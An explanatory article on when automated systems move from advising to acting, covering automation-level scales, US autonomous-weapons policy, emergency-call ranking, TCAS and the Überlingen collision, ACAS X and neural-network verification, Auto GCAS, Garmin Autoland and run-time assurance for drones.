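# Letting AI act, not only advise, in narrow operational tasks: drone routes, threat ranking and emergency response

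## The difference between advising and acting

Police forces, fire services, armies and drone operators use artificial intelligence to plan routes, pick out threats and sort calls for help. In most of this work, the system proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. In some narrow tasks, people have begun to let the system carry out its own decisions within limits they set beforehand. Bill Edwards, who retired from the US military in 2018 and now directs counter-drone operations and training at the engineering firm ENSCO, calls this power "actionable authority". His February 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, *Disciplined Autonomy*, gives three examples, none of which is the firing of a weapon: adjusting a drone's route in flight, ranking threats by priority, and making tactical recommendations to first responders.

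Edwards argues that an organisation's use of AI should pass through six stages, and he places the change from advising to acting in the third. In the first stage, Understand, the system only combines camera, radar and radio signals into a picture for an operator. In Investigate, it compares what it has found with known patterns and estimates the risk, but people keep the authority to act. In Decide, it begins to "recommend or execute actions within tightly defined operational constraints". In Normalize, such decisions are a routine part of the standard procedure for patrols or for flights beyond the operator's sight. Edwards worries about complacency at this stage, because people can miss the rare failures of a system that usually works. In Continuously Refine, the organisation retrains the system and changes its policies as conditions shift. In the last stage, Mature, people define the goals,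 the constraints and the authority to escalate, and the system executes.

He expects AI to execute most tactical decisions by 2035. Drones would take off on their own when an emergency call comes in, people would approve policies and leave individual actions to machines, and one person would oversee dozens or even hundreds of aircraft.

This article is a practitioner's opinion, not a study. Edwards reports no experiment and counts no incidents. This matters most for his empirical claim that most failures of automation occur at the Decide stage, for which he offers no data. He also works in the trade whose growth he predicts. The article does offer an operational account of where authority is transferred, from someone who trains people to run such systems.

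Even that account is unclear where it says "recommend or execute". Suppose a drone is heading towards a storm. If its software only draws a detour on the operator's screen and waits for approval, the drone flies into the storm when the operator is away. If the software can fly the detour itself, the drone avoids the storm even when the operator is away. The sensors, algorithm and detour are the same in both cases. Only the second drone has any authority, yet both fit Edwards's third stage, and he writes that actionable authority is its key characteristic "regardless of implementation style".

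### Ten levels and four functions

Human factors researchers had terms for this distinction long before drones were common. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and proposed ten levels of automation. They proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. The table below follows the shortened version of the list that later writers usually reprint, and its last column explains what each level implies.

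| Level | What the computer does | What must happen before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | A person chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A person chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A person accepts it and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion | A person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a wait | Nobody vetoes it in time |
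| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if it so decides | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Nothing |

At levels 1 to 4, the system only advises. At level 5 it acts by consent, which means a person must approve each action. At level 6 it acts by exception, going ahead unless a person stops it in time. Moving from level 5 to level 6 can be as simple as changing a software default. Actionable authority begins at level 6 because the system no longer needs a person's approval to act.

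The scale has well-known faults. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) notes that the title of the 1978 original limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied them to whole systems, where they mean much less. The paper also points out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough; a car that cannot handle traffic is still fully autonomous at following an empty road. In the original wording of level 6, which the paper reproduces, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the shortened version allows only "a restricted time to veto". Although the wording implies that the person can stop the machine, the original diagram of who does what contains no stop function.

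*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly fixes the problem of giving a whole system one level of automation. It splits a task into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For an emergency call, these might be transcribing the call, estimating its seriousness, choosing a drone and launching it. A dispatch centre can fully automate transcription but still require a person to launch the drone, so it makes little sense to assign one level to the whole centre.

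Edwards's stages only partly match these four functions. Understand is roughly acquiring information, and Investigate is roughly analysing it. Decide covers both remaining functions, which blurs the difference between advising and acting. His last three stages describe how far the organisation has grown used to the machine, rather than further functions it performs.

### In the loop and on the loop

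Two phrases have largely replaced the numbers in public debate. A human in the loop must approve each action, and a human on the loop supervises and may intervene. The phrases correspond to consent and exception, at least when people use them carefully, but often they don't. Edwards describes good governance as "human-on-the-loop", but elsewhere in the article he keeps the human in the loop until the technology is ready to operate without one.

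Loose terminology can cause confusion about military policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that a four-star US general said in 2021 that he would insist on a human in any decision to use lethal force on a person, and that a news outlet then presented this as official policy. No such requirement existed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, then in its 2012 version, did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 version asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows for either human approval or human supervision. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Writing about that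 update, a contributor to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, complained that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons.

The directive, as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that a supervisor can stop still meets this definition, because it can fire if the supervisor does nothing.

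Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of the US military's rules for choosing targets, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revision calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing present practice, while the chapter that envisions these systems is about the future of targeting.

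Consent is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experimenters have studied this bias in several kinds of work. Edwards considers it most dangerous at his Decide stage, because people may stop questioning the system even when conditions no longer match its designers' assumptions. An operator who approves every proposal within a second has in effect turned level 5 into level 7 without any change to the code.

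Supervisors who step in only to veto an AI's actions get bored. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) notes from research on vigilance that people find it very difficult to hold focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, while a supervision shift lasts about eight hours. Operators may therefore have a veto, both formally and in the software, that depends on sustained attention they are bad at maintaining.

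### What bounds a delegation

Whether it is reckless or routine to let an AI act depends mostly on the operating limits. Suppose a fire service lets a drone choose its own route to an emergency. The permission needs to cover a limited area, say within three kilometres of the station and no higher than 100 metres. It also needs an expiry date, so that permission given during a flood in March does not still hold in August. Finally, it needs to list the actions the drone may take and the resources each may use. For example, the drone may detour, hover or land on the battery it has, but may not summon a second drone.

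Some of these actions are easier to undo than others. A detour adds a minute, and the drone can turn back. A landing in the middle of a road is harder to correct, and dropping a package on someone can't be undone. It seems reasonable to let the AI take easily reversed actions freely and to require human consent for irreversible ones, though a service that does so has to accept that waiting for consent may make the action come too late.

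Somebody must also be able to revoke the permission, and the crew should know who that is and how long the order takes to reach the aircraft. Of all the limits on the system, designers most need to specify what it does when the radio link fails. Under action by consent, a broken link is safe in one respect, because no approval arrives and so no new action follows, though the drone still has to do something while it is in the air. Under action by exception, the system treats silence as permission, including the silence of a broken link. A drone at level 6 that loses contact is therefore at level 7 or higher from that moment, unless its designers have programmed it to treat a lost link as a veto.

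The US weapons directive contains most of these limits in legal form. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing, as the fuller extract in ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons* shows. Under an older version of the directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it was not allowed to select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. That version also allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but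 not to select humans as targets.

Writing a limit down does not enforce it, but engineers can build it into the machine. One method is run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller's command would breach a safety limit.

### When a ranking decides

Threat ranking looks like advice because the system orders detected objects or events by estimated danger and a person chooses from the list. This is level 2 or 3 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. Johnson and colleagues doubted that such steps belong so low on the scale. They asked who holds the power when whoever fetches the options can also filter them, and the person receiving them has no other way of knowing what the options were.

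In a hypothetical case, forty calls reach a dispatch centre in an hour, and the staff can handle ten. Software ranks the calls, and the dispatchers take them from the top. For the first ten, the ranking is advice, because a dispatcher hears each caller and can disagree with it. For the other thirty, the ranking determines what happens in that hour. If the software ranks a stroke 31st because the caller was calm, the patient gets no help in that hour, and no person has made that decision or will notice it.

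When software ranks emergency calls, dispatchers can catch the trivial calls it ranks too high but not the grave ones it ranks too low, because they never reach those. The staff may then think highly of the software, since every mistake they saw was harmless. Requiring human approval for each response doesn't fix this, because approval applies only to the calls somebody reaches. The centre could instead have staff open a few random calls from the part of the list they don't reach, or move calls up the list the longer they wait.

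How much authority a ranking has therefore depends on how long the list is relative to the attention available for it. With ten calls and ten slots, the same software would be giving advice. Edwards forecasts that by 2035 systems will classify and prioritise threats before a human receives any alert. With such a system, it matters how often anyone checks what did not become an alert.

### A time budget

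The usual argument for letting a machine act is that people are too slow, and one can check it case by case with simple arithmetic. Consent is possible only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time the event allows.*

In an illustrative case, a drone flies at 15 metres per second towards a light aircraft approaching at 45, so the gap closes at 60 metres per second. The drone's sensor detects the aircraft at 1,200 metres, 20 seconds before they would meet. Getting out of the way takes 6 seconds, which leaves 14. The operator needs 4 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to understand the situation and 3 to decide, and sending the command takes 1 second. That adds up to 13 seconds, so the drone can wait for the operator's consent with one second to spare.

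If haze cuts the detection range to 600 metres, the aircraft is only 10 seconds away when it is detected. The manoeuvre still takes 6 seconds, which leaves the operator 4 seconds for a job that takes 13. Training might shorten that job, but not nearly enough; Cummings puts the lag of human nerves and muscles alone at about half a second. To avoid the aircraft, the drone has to turn without waiting for the operator's approval.

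Action by exception does not give the operator meaningful control here. To veto the turn sensibly, she must notice, understand, decide and transmit in the same 4 seconds she would have to approve it. When there is too little time for considered consent, a considered veto is not possible either. The two arrangements differ only in what happens by default if she does not respond in time. Calling her a human on the loop in such a case overstates her influence on the flight.

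Other tasks may be delegated even when no single decision is urgent. If a storm is ten minutes ahead of a drone, the operator has ample time to approve a new route. Her approval is useful because, as Cummings explains, route-planning algorithms are fast but brittle. They use only the variables that their designers identified and could quantify, and a person may know about an accident or a change in the weather that is missing from the algorithm's data. But if one operator oversees a hundred drones, and each needs a 12-second decision every ten minutes, she has 1,200 seconds of work in every 600. Fifty drones would take all her time, and with more than fifty she could not review every decision. The case for autonomy then rests on staffing, a problem the employer could also solve by hiring more operators.

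An approaching aircraft's speed sets the deadline for responding to it, but the tempo of military targeting is partly a matter of policy. Oliverio (2026) reported from a hearing in Washington the worry in her title, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Under the new US targeting doctrine, as Bloomberg describes it, AI is expected to shorten the path from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations". The doctrine's justification is that adversaries are speeding up too. That is plainly right for an incoming missile, but much weaker for a building that will still be there in an hour. If officers are too slow to check a target like that, the army may simply have given them too little time.

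### Authority and accountability

Edwards closes with the maxim "You can delegate authority, but not responsibility." A person can give a subordinate or a machine authority, meaning permission to act, and can take it back. In his view, humans remain legally and ethically accountable for what follows, however much the machine does. He asserts this more than he argues for it, though it matches the US directive. According to the extract published by the ICRC, the directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

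The maxim leaves open which human is responsible. Philosophers dispute whether there always is one, and call a case where nobody seems fairly to blame a responsibility gap. Even if someone is always responsible, it is hard to decide who that is in the case of the drone in the haze. If the drone turns into a power line, the operator is the obvious person to blame, because her name is on the log and she had a stop button. But she had only 4 seconds to react, while the people who chose the sensor's range, the number of drones on her screen and the manoeuvres the software could make without approval had months to decide.

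## Collision avoidance, from advice to automatic manoeuvre

Airline pilots faced the problem of the drone in the haze long before drone operators did. Two airliners at cruising height can close on each other at 700 knots, so crews ten miles apart have less than a minute to avoid each other. Since 1990, airliners have carried equipment that calculates an escape and tells the pilots aloud to climb or descend. Engineers and regulators have since gradually shifted more of the manoeuvre from the pilots to the machine. Radar and flight recorders have preserved the machine's advice and the pilots' responses, making this the longest record of a machine moving from advice to action.

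### How TCAS picks a direction

Work on systems like the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, according to the booklet on TCAS II by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Pilots began acting on TCAS in stages. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype on scheduled flights for about 900 hours, with the displays hidden from the pilots while observers monitored its performance. In 1987, the airline let its pilots see the displays and manoeuvre in response to them for about another 1,200 hours.

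TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. The replies give each aircraft's distance and usually its height, and successive distances give the closing speed. The software then calculates tau, the approximate number of seconds until the two aircraft are closest:

*tau = distance ÷ closing speed.*

The designers used time because distance alone is a poor guide to danger. One nautical mile is comfortable for two aircraft flying side by side, but two aircraft closing at 700 knots cover it in about five seconds. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" when tau falls to 48 seconds. When it falls to 35, they hear a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. At a closing speed of 710 knots, those times correspond to about 9.5 and 6.9 nautical miles. Longer warning times would protect more airspace but produce more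 needless alarms.

When two aircraft drift together slowly, tau stays large even when they are very near. TCAS therefore also has a minimum distance, 1.1 nautical miles at cruising height, inside which the horizontal test counts as met whatever the closing speed. A similar test applies to height, and the crew gets an instruction only when both tests are met.

To choose a direction, the software projects the other aircraft's path and simulates both a climb and a descent by its own aircraft, assuming the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

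In its safety studies, the FAA estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. The studies also showed that it would cause a few new ones. The estimate depends on pilots responding the way the software was designed for.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, one crew did not follow the advice of its collision avoidance system. A Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, and a control centre in Zurich was handling both. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's bureau for investigating air accidents.

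| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
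| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its descent; the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. Either set of instructions alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. The crew did not consider that TCAS had very likely just instructed the other aircraft to descend.

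The controller didn't know about the TCAS instructions. He was working alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had disconnected the direct telephone lines for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to reach Zurich. According to the BFU, the controller gave his instruction at least a minute too late to preserve the required separation.

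The BFU also blamed the rules. One paragraph of the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, but another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and presented TCAS as a help when there was no contact with controllers. Although the engineers had settled which way each aircraft should go, nobody had given this crew a rule they could apply in half a minute when instructions from TCAS and the controller conflicted.

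The BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so is too dangerous. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), ICAO and national authorities gave TCAS precedence. The BFU described TCAS as "a semi-automatic system", as quoted by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. The description fits because pilots were left to carry out decisions made by TCAS. They must accept its suggestion in all but exceptional cases, so it isn't really advice, even though TCAS looks like level 4 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, where the machine makes a single suggestion that a person may accept.

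### When pilots do not follow

Even after pilots were required to follow TCAS instructions, they did not usually do so. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, studied twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace for *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. In more than nine million flight hours, they found 1,084 encounters in which TCAS gave at least one aircraft an instruction, about one for every 8,300 hours. They then checked whether pilots followed the 1,176 first instructions that lasted at least eight seconds.

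*What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's summary of the work, counted only 38% of instructions as followed and 58% as either ignored or flown in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, put the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%. FlightGlobal reported that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, and that opposite reactions reached 22%. *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, in Airbus's safety magazine, put incorrect responses at more than 40%. The percentages vary partly because Drozdowski and Michalski revised the study and scored the responses in two ways.

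The 38% figure is unfair to the pilots. Under ICAO's standard model, a pilot takes 5 seconds to react and a level aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate, a total of 8.1 seconds. A pilot who matched the model could therefore fail a test at 8 seconds. At 12 seconds, compliance was much better, but pilots still flew almost a third of the instructions incorrectly, which slow reactions can't explain.

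Michalski and Drozdowski did not look into the pilots' reasons, but one may be that the instructions often look unnecessary. According to FAA training slides from 2024, an instruction does not necessarily mean that the aircraft nearly collided or broke separation rules. A pilot who sees the other aircraft levelling off a thousand feet below may decide to ignore TCAS, usually without harm. This is the reverse of automation bias. Following the instructions still matters in the rare case where the pilot has misjudged, and the radar data show that aircraft passed at greater vertical distances when crews followed them correctly.

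Pilots also misunderstood some instructions. Earlier versions of TCAS could announce "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". It also allowed TCAS to reverse an instruction in more situations, including some where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, as happened at Überlingen.

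Airbus went further and let the autopilot, when engaged, fly the instructed climb or descent while the crew watches. Previously, pilots had to disconnect the autopilot and follow an unfamiliar indicator by hand, and they often overreacted, according to FlightGlobal. If they are flying by hand, the normal guidance display now shows them what to do. A European research programme tested automatic responses in Toulouse in 2011, and SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* reports a delay of no more than four seconds. That is only one second less than TCAS allows a pilot, so most of the benefit probably comes from flying the right manoeuvre every time.

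The change has reached the world's fleet slowly. All A350s and A380s have the function, but only 31% of A320-family aircraft had it in September 2021, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an article in the aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary.

### ACAS X: a table of prices

TCAS consists of rules that engineers wrote by hand, and each new version has added exceptions to correct the faults of the last. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out when to alert. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) set out the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed ACAS X for the FAA.

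The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty. The model has states, which for vertical manoeuvres include the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are horizontally close, and any instruction already in force. It has actions, such as saying nothing or announcing "climb". It also has probabilities for what happens next, which depend only on the current state and action, and costs for things like collisions, alerts and reversed instructions. The total expected cost *J* of taking action *a* in state *s* is

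*J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′).*

Here *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of moving to the next state *s′*, and the last term is the cost of acting as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over every possible next state. A computer on the ground starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards to build a table of costs for every state and action. In flight, the software estimates the current state from its sensors, looks up the costs in the table and takes the action with the lowest cost.

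Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. An aircraft is climbing towards yours and has an 80% chance of levelling off safely below. If it keeps climbing and your pilot does not act, there is a 15% chance of a collision.

- Never alerting costs 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.
- Alerting now cuts the chance of a collision to 0.2%, so it costs 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012.
- Waiting a second and alerting only if the aircraft keeps climbing leaves a 1.5% chance of a collision in that case. It costs 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.015) = 0.005.

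Waiting has the lowest expected penalty, so the system stays silent for another second. Waiting carries a 0.3% overall chance of a collision, compared with 0.2% for alerting at once, but it avoids four out of five alerts. If needless alerts teach pilots to ignore TCAS, as the European data might suggest, the extra risk could be worth accepting. People have to decide how many needless alerts are as bad as one collision, because no calculation can determine that. The table then applies their choice to every encounter.

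### Drones, and what a proof can miss

ACAS Xu is the version for larger drones, and it can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its table for turn advice took up more than two gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Lopez, Brush and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to imitate the table. A later design divided the job among 45 small networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. It scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

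Compression creates a new risk. Engineers can look up any entry in a table, but a network only approximates those entries, and testing it in a million situations reveals little about how it behaves in the ones in between. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) presents software of the same name for proving statements about such networks. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units that are either on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. The software rules out large groups of combinations at once. It either proves that a statement holds for every input in a given range or finds an input for which the statement is false.

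Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the networks they checked for this never output "no alert" within the specified range of distances and speeds. They also found that a network could fail when the two aircraft were far apart in height and the drone already had an instruction to turn weakly left. The network should have kept or cancelled that instruction, but for some inputs it did neither. Their verification software ran out of time on another statement.

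Each of these proofs covers a single output at one instant. A collision depends on a series of outputs, each of which moves the drone and changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022) checked such series in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. Even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, a drone that responded instantly and another aircraft that only flew straight, they found starting positions from which the networks steered the drone into a collision. This shows that a network can pass most of its formal tests and still fail at the task it was built for. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that a finished ACAS Xu product is unsafe.

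A third version, ACAS sXu, is for small drones, which often lack the power and space for an airliner's surveillance equipment. It can use other sources of information about nearby traffic, including sensors on the ground. The US standards body RTCA published the system's technical standard, DO-396, in December 2022. The standard does not require anyone to fit the system; national law determines whether a drone must detect and avoid other aircraft.

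### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The autopilot on an Airbus acts while two pilots watch. The US Air Force gave more authority to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, whose pilot may be unconscious when the system acts. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored terrain map and continually calculates whether a recovery started now would still clear the ground. When almost no margin remains, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot seconds later, once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

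The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. Under the first rule, the system should do nothing if its data are bad, even if the aircraft is about to crash. Under the second, it should wait while a competent pilot could still be flying low on purpose. Fighter pilots often do this, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that pilots would leave it on. Auto GCAS is therefore an early example of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the complex controller.

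Requiring the pilot's consent would not work when the pilot is unconscious. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, after which Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and recovered it. He could not have approved or vetoed the recovery. A conscious pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog, a trade site.

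*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. AFRL also claims the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which it says cause three quarters of F-16 deaths. AFRL helped develop the system, so the 98% figure deserves more caution than the count of saves, each of which refers to a particular aircraft and crew.

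Before the Air Force fitted the system, testers made 103 flights and triggered 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560. The rate in service could be higher, because test pilots who deliberately dive at hills don't reproduce every way a pilot can get into danger.

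### Autoland chooses an airport

Auto GCAS makes one decision and then returns control to the pilot, whereas Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, takes over the rest of the flight. A passenger can start Autoland with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can start automatically. It picks an airport and a route, announces the emergency by radio, descends, lands and stops on the runway.

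Garmin's Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver with two pilots and no passengers aboard. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quoted an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system had activated, which left it unclear whether the pilots could still fly. FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* later reported that the aircraft had lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, that Autoland had activated itself, and that both pilots had stayed conscious. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on.

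Autoland was acting by exception, meaning it would proceed unless the pilots stopped it, and the two pilots, who were still able to fly, chose not to. FLYING attributes their choice to complex flying conditions. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports a statement from the aircraft's operator praising their judgement. The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but it was a weak test of whether Autoland can choose well between several unfamiliar airports. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, which was the obvious choice because the King Air was already heading there from Aspen.

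### Learning and responsibility

Of these systems, only the ACAS Xu networks learned their behaviour from examples, which came from a table that engineers had already computed. For ACAS X, Lincoln Laboratory used US radar recordings to model how aircraft behave in encounters, but the table itself is calculated and does not change in flight. TCAS, the Airbus function, Auto GCAS and Autoland follow rules that engineers wrote in advance.

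Legal responsibility has changed much less than the level of automation. Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for an aircraft and has final authority over it, whether TCAS advises a climb, an Airbus autopilot flies the climb or Autoland lands the aircraft. The same applies to the remote pilot of a drone fitted with ACAS Xu or sXu. The Air Force likewise makes the pilot in command of an F-16 responsible for the aircraft. Under ICAO's procedures, however, a controller stops being responsible for keeping an aircraft apart from the others affected once its crew leaves its clearance to follow TCAS. That responsibility resumes when the conflict is over and the aircraft is back on its clearance.

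In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air navigation company of negligent homicide over the staffing and maintenance arrangements on the night of the Überlingen collision, although they had not made the final decisions. Autoland may make the pilot's legal responsibility even less meaningful. If the King Air's pilots had passed out, one of them would still have been the pilot in command, legally responsible for a landing that neither could have influenced.

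## Changing a drone's route inside enforced limits

Autoland chooses a new destination once, in an emergency. Drone software may have to change a route several times on an ordinary flight because of weather, closed airspace or a low battery. An operator with dozens of drones cannot approve every change. Software that reroutes them without approval needs limits it cannot exceed.

### A simulated fuel shortage

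In December 2025, Skunk Works, the advanced development arm of the defence company Lockheed Martin, announced a test in which AI rearranged a drone mission after a simulated problem in flight. According to Lockheed Martin (2025), the test used a Stalker XE aircraft and an Alta X 2.0 drone, and covered several kinds of fuel problem. Within seconds, software in the ground control system drew up new plans and showed them to the operator, who could go through the options with a chat assistant. Once the operator picked one, the software gave the Stalker's tasks to the Alta X and ordered the Stalker back to base.

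The software therefore needed the operator's approval to act, although one approval covered commands to two aircraft, which saved the operator some work. Lockheed Martin nevertheless presented the test as showing that AI can "automatically adjust an unmanned mission". iHLS's *No Need to Panic* adds that the options included sending the drone home and moving the mission to a second aircraft, but it describes the fuel problem as if it were real. *Lockheed demos AI battle management system that can improvise* (Montalbano, 2025) makes clear that Lockheed simulated the problem.

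Lockheed Martin did not publish the number of trials, how often the software's plans were good, or how long the operator would have taken without the software. The missing time comparison matters because speed is the main benefit the company claims. The company also did not explain what would have happened if a plan had been unsafe, for example by sending the Alta X further than its battery could carry it. In this test the operator was there to catch such a plan, but software that could act without approval would need another safeguard.

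### A planner, a monitor and a backup

Testing the planning software until nobody doubts it would take far too long. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Run-time assurance instead checks each command during the flight, so that safety does not depend on the planner being right.

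The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). It has a primary controller that does the job well but that nobody has fully verified, which may be a neural network, a route planner or a human pilot. A backup controller takes a simple, safe action such as stopping or flying home. A monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to break a limit, and decision logic selects which controller's command reaches the aircraft. Airliners have used the idea for years. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

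It is not enough for the monitor to check that the aircraft is within its limits now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but it cannot stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check that the backup could still save the aircraft after the next command. For a drone, the loop might run like this:

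1. The planner proposes a command, such as flying straight on for another second.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would leave the drone.
3. Starting from that predicted position and speed, the monitor simulates the backup, for instance by braking as hard as possible.
4. If the simulated drone stays within every limit and ends up somewhere it can safely remain, the planner's command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.
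5. A second later, the loop starts again.

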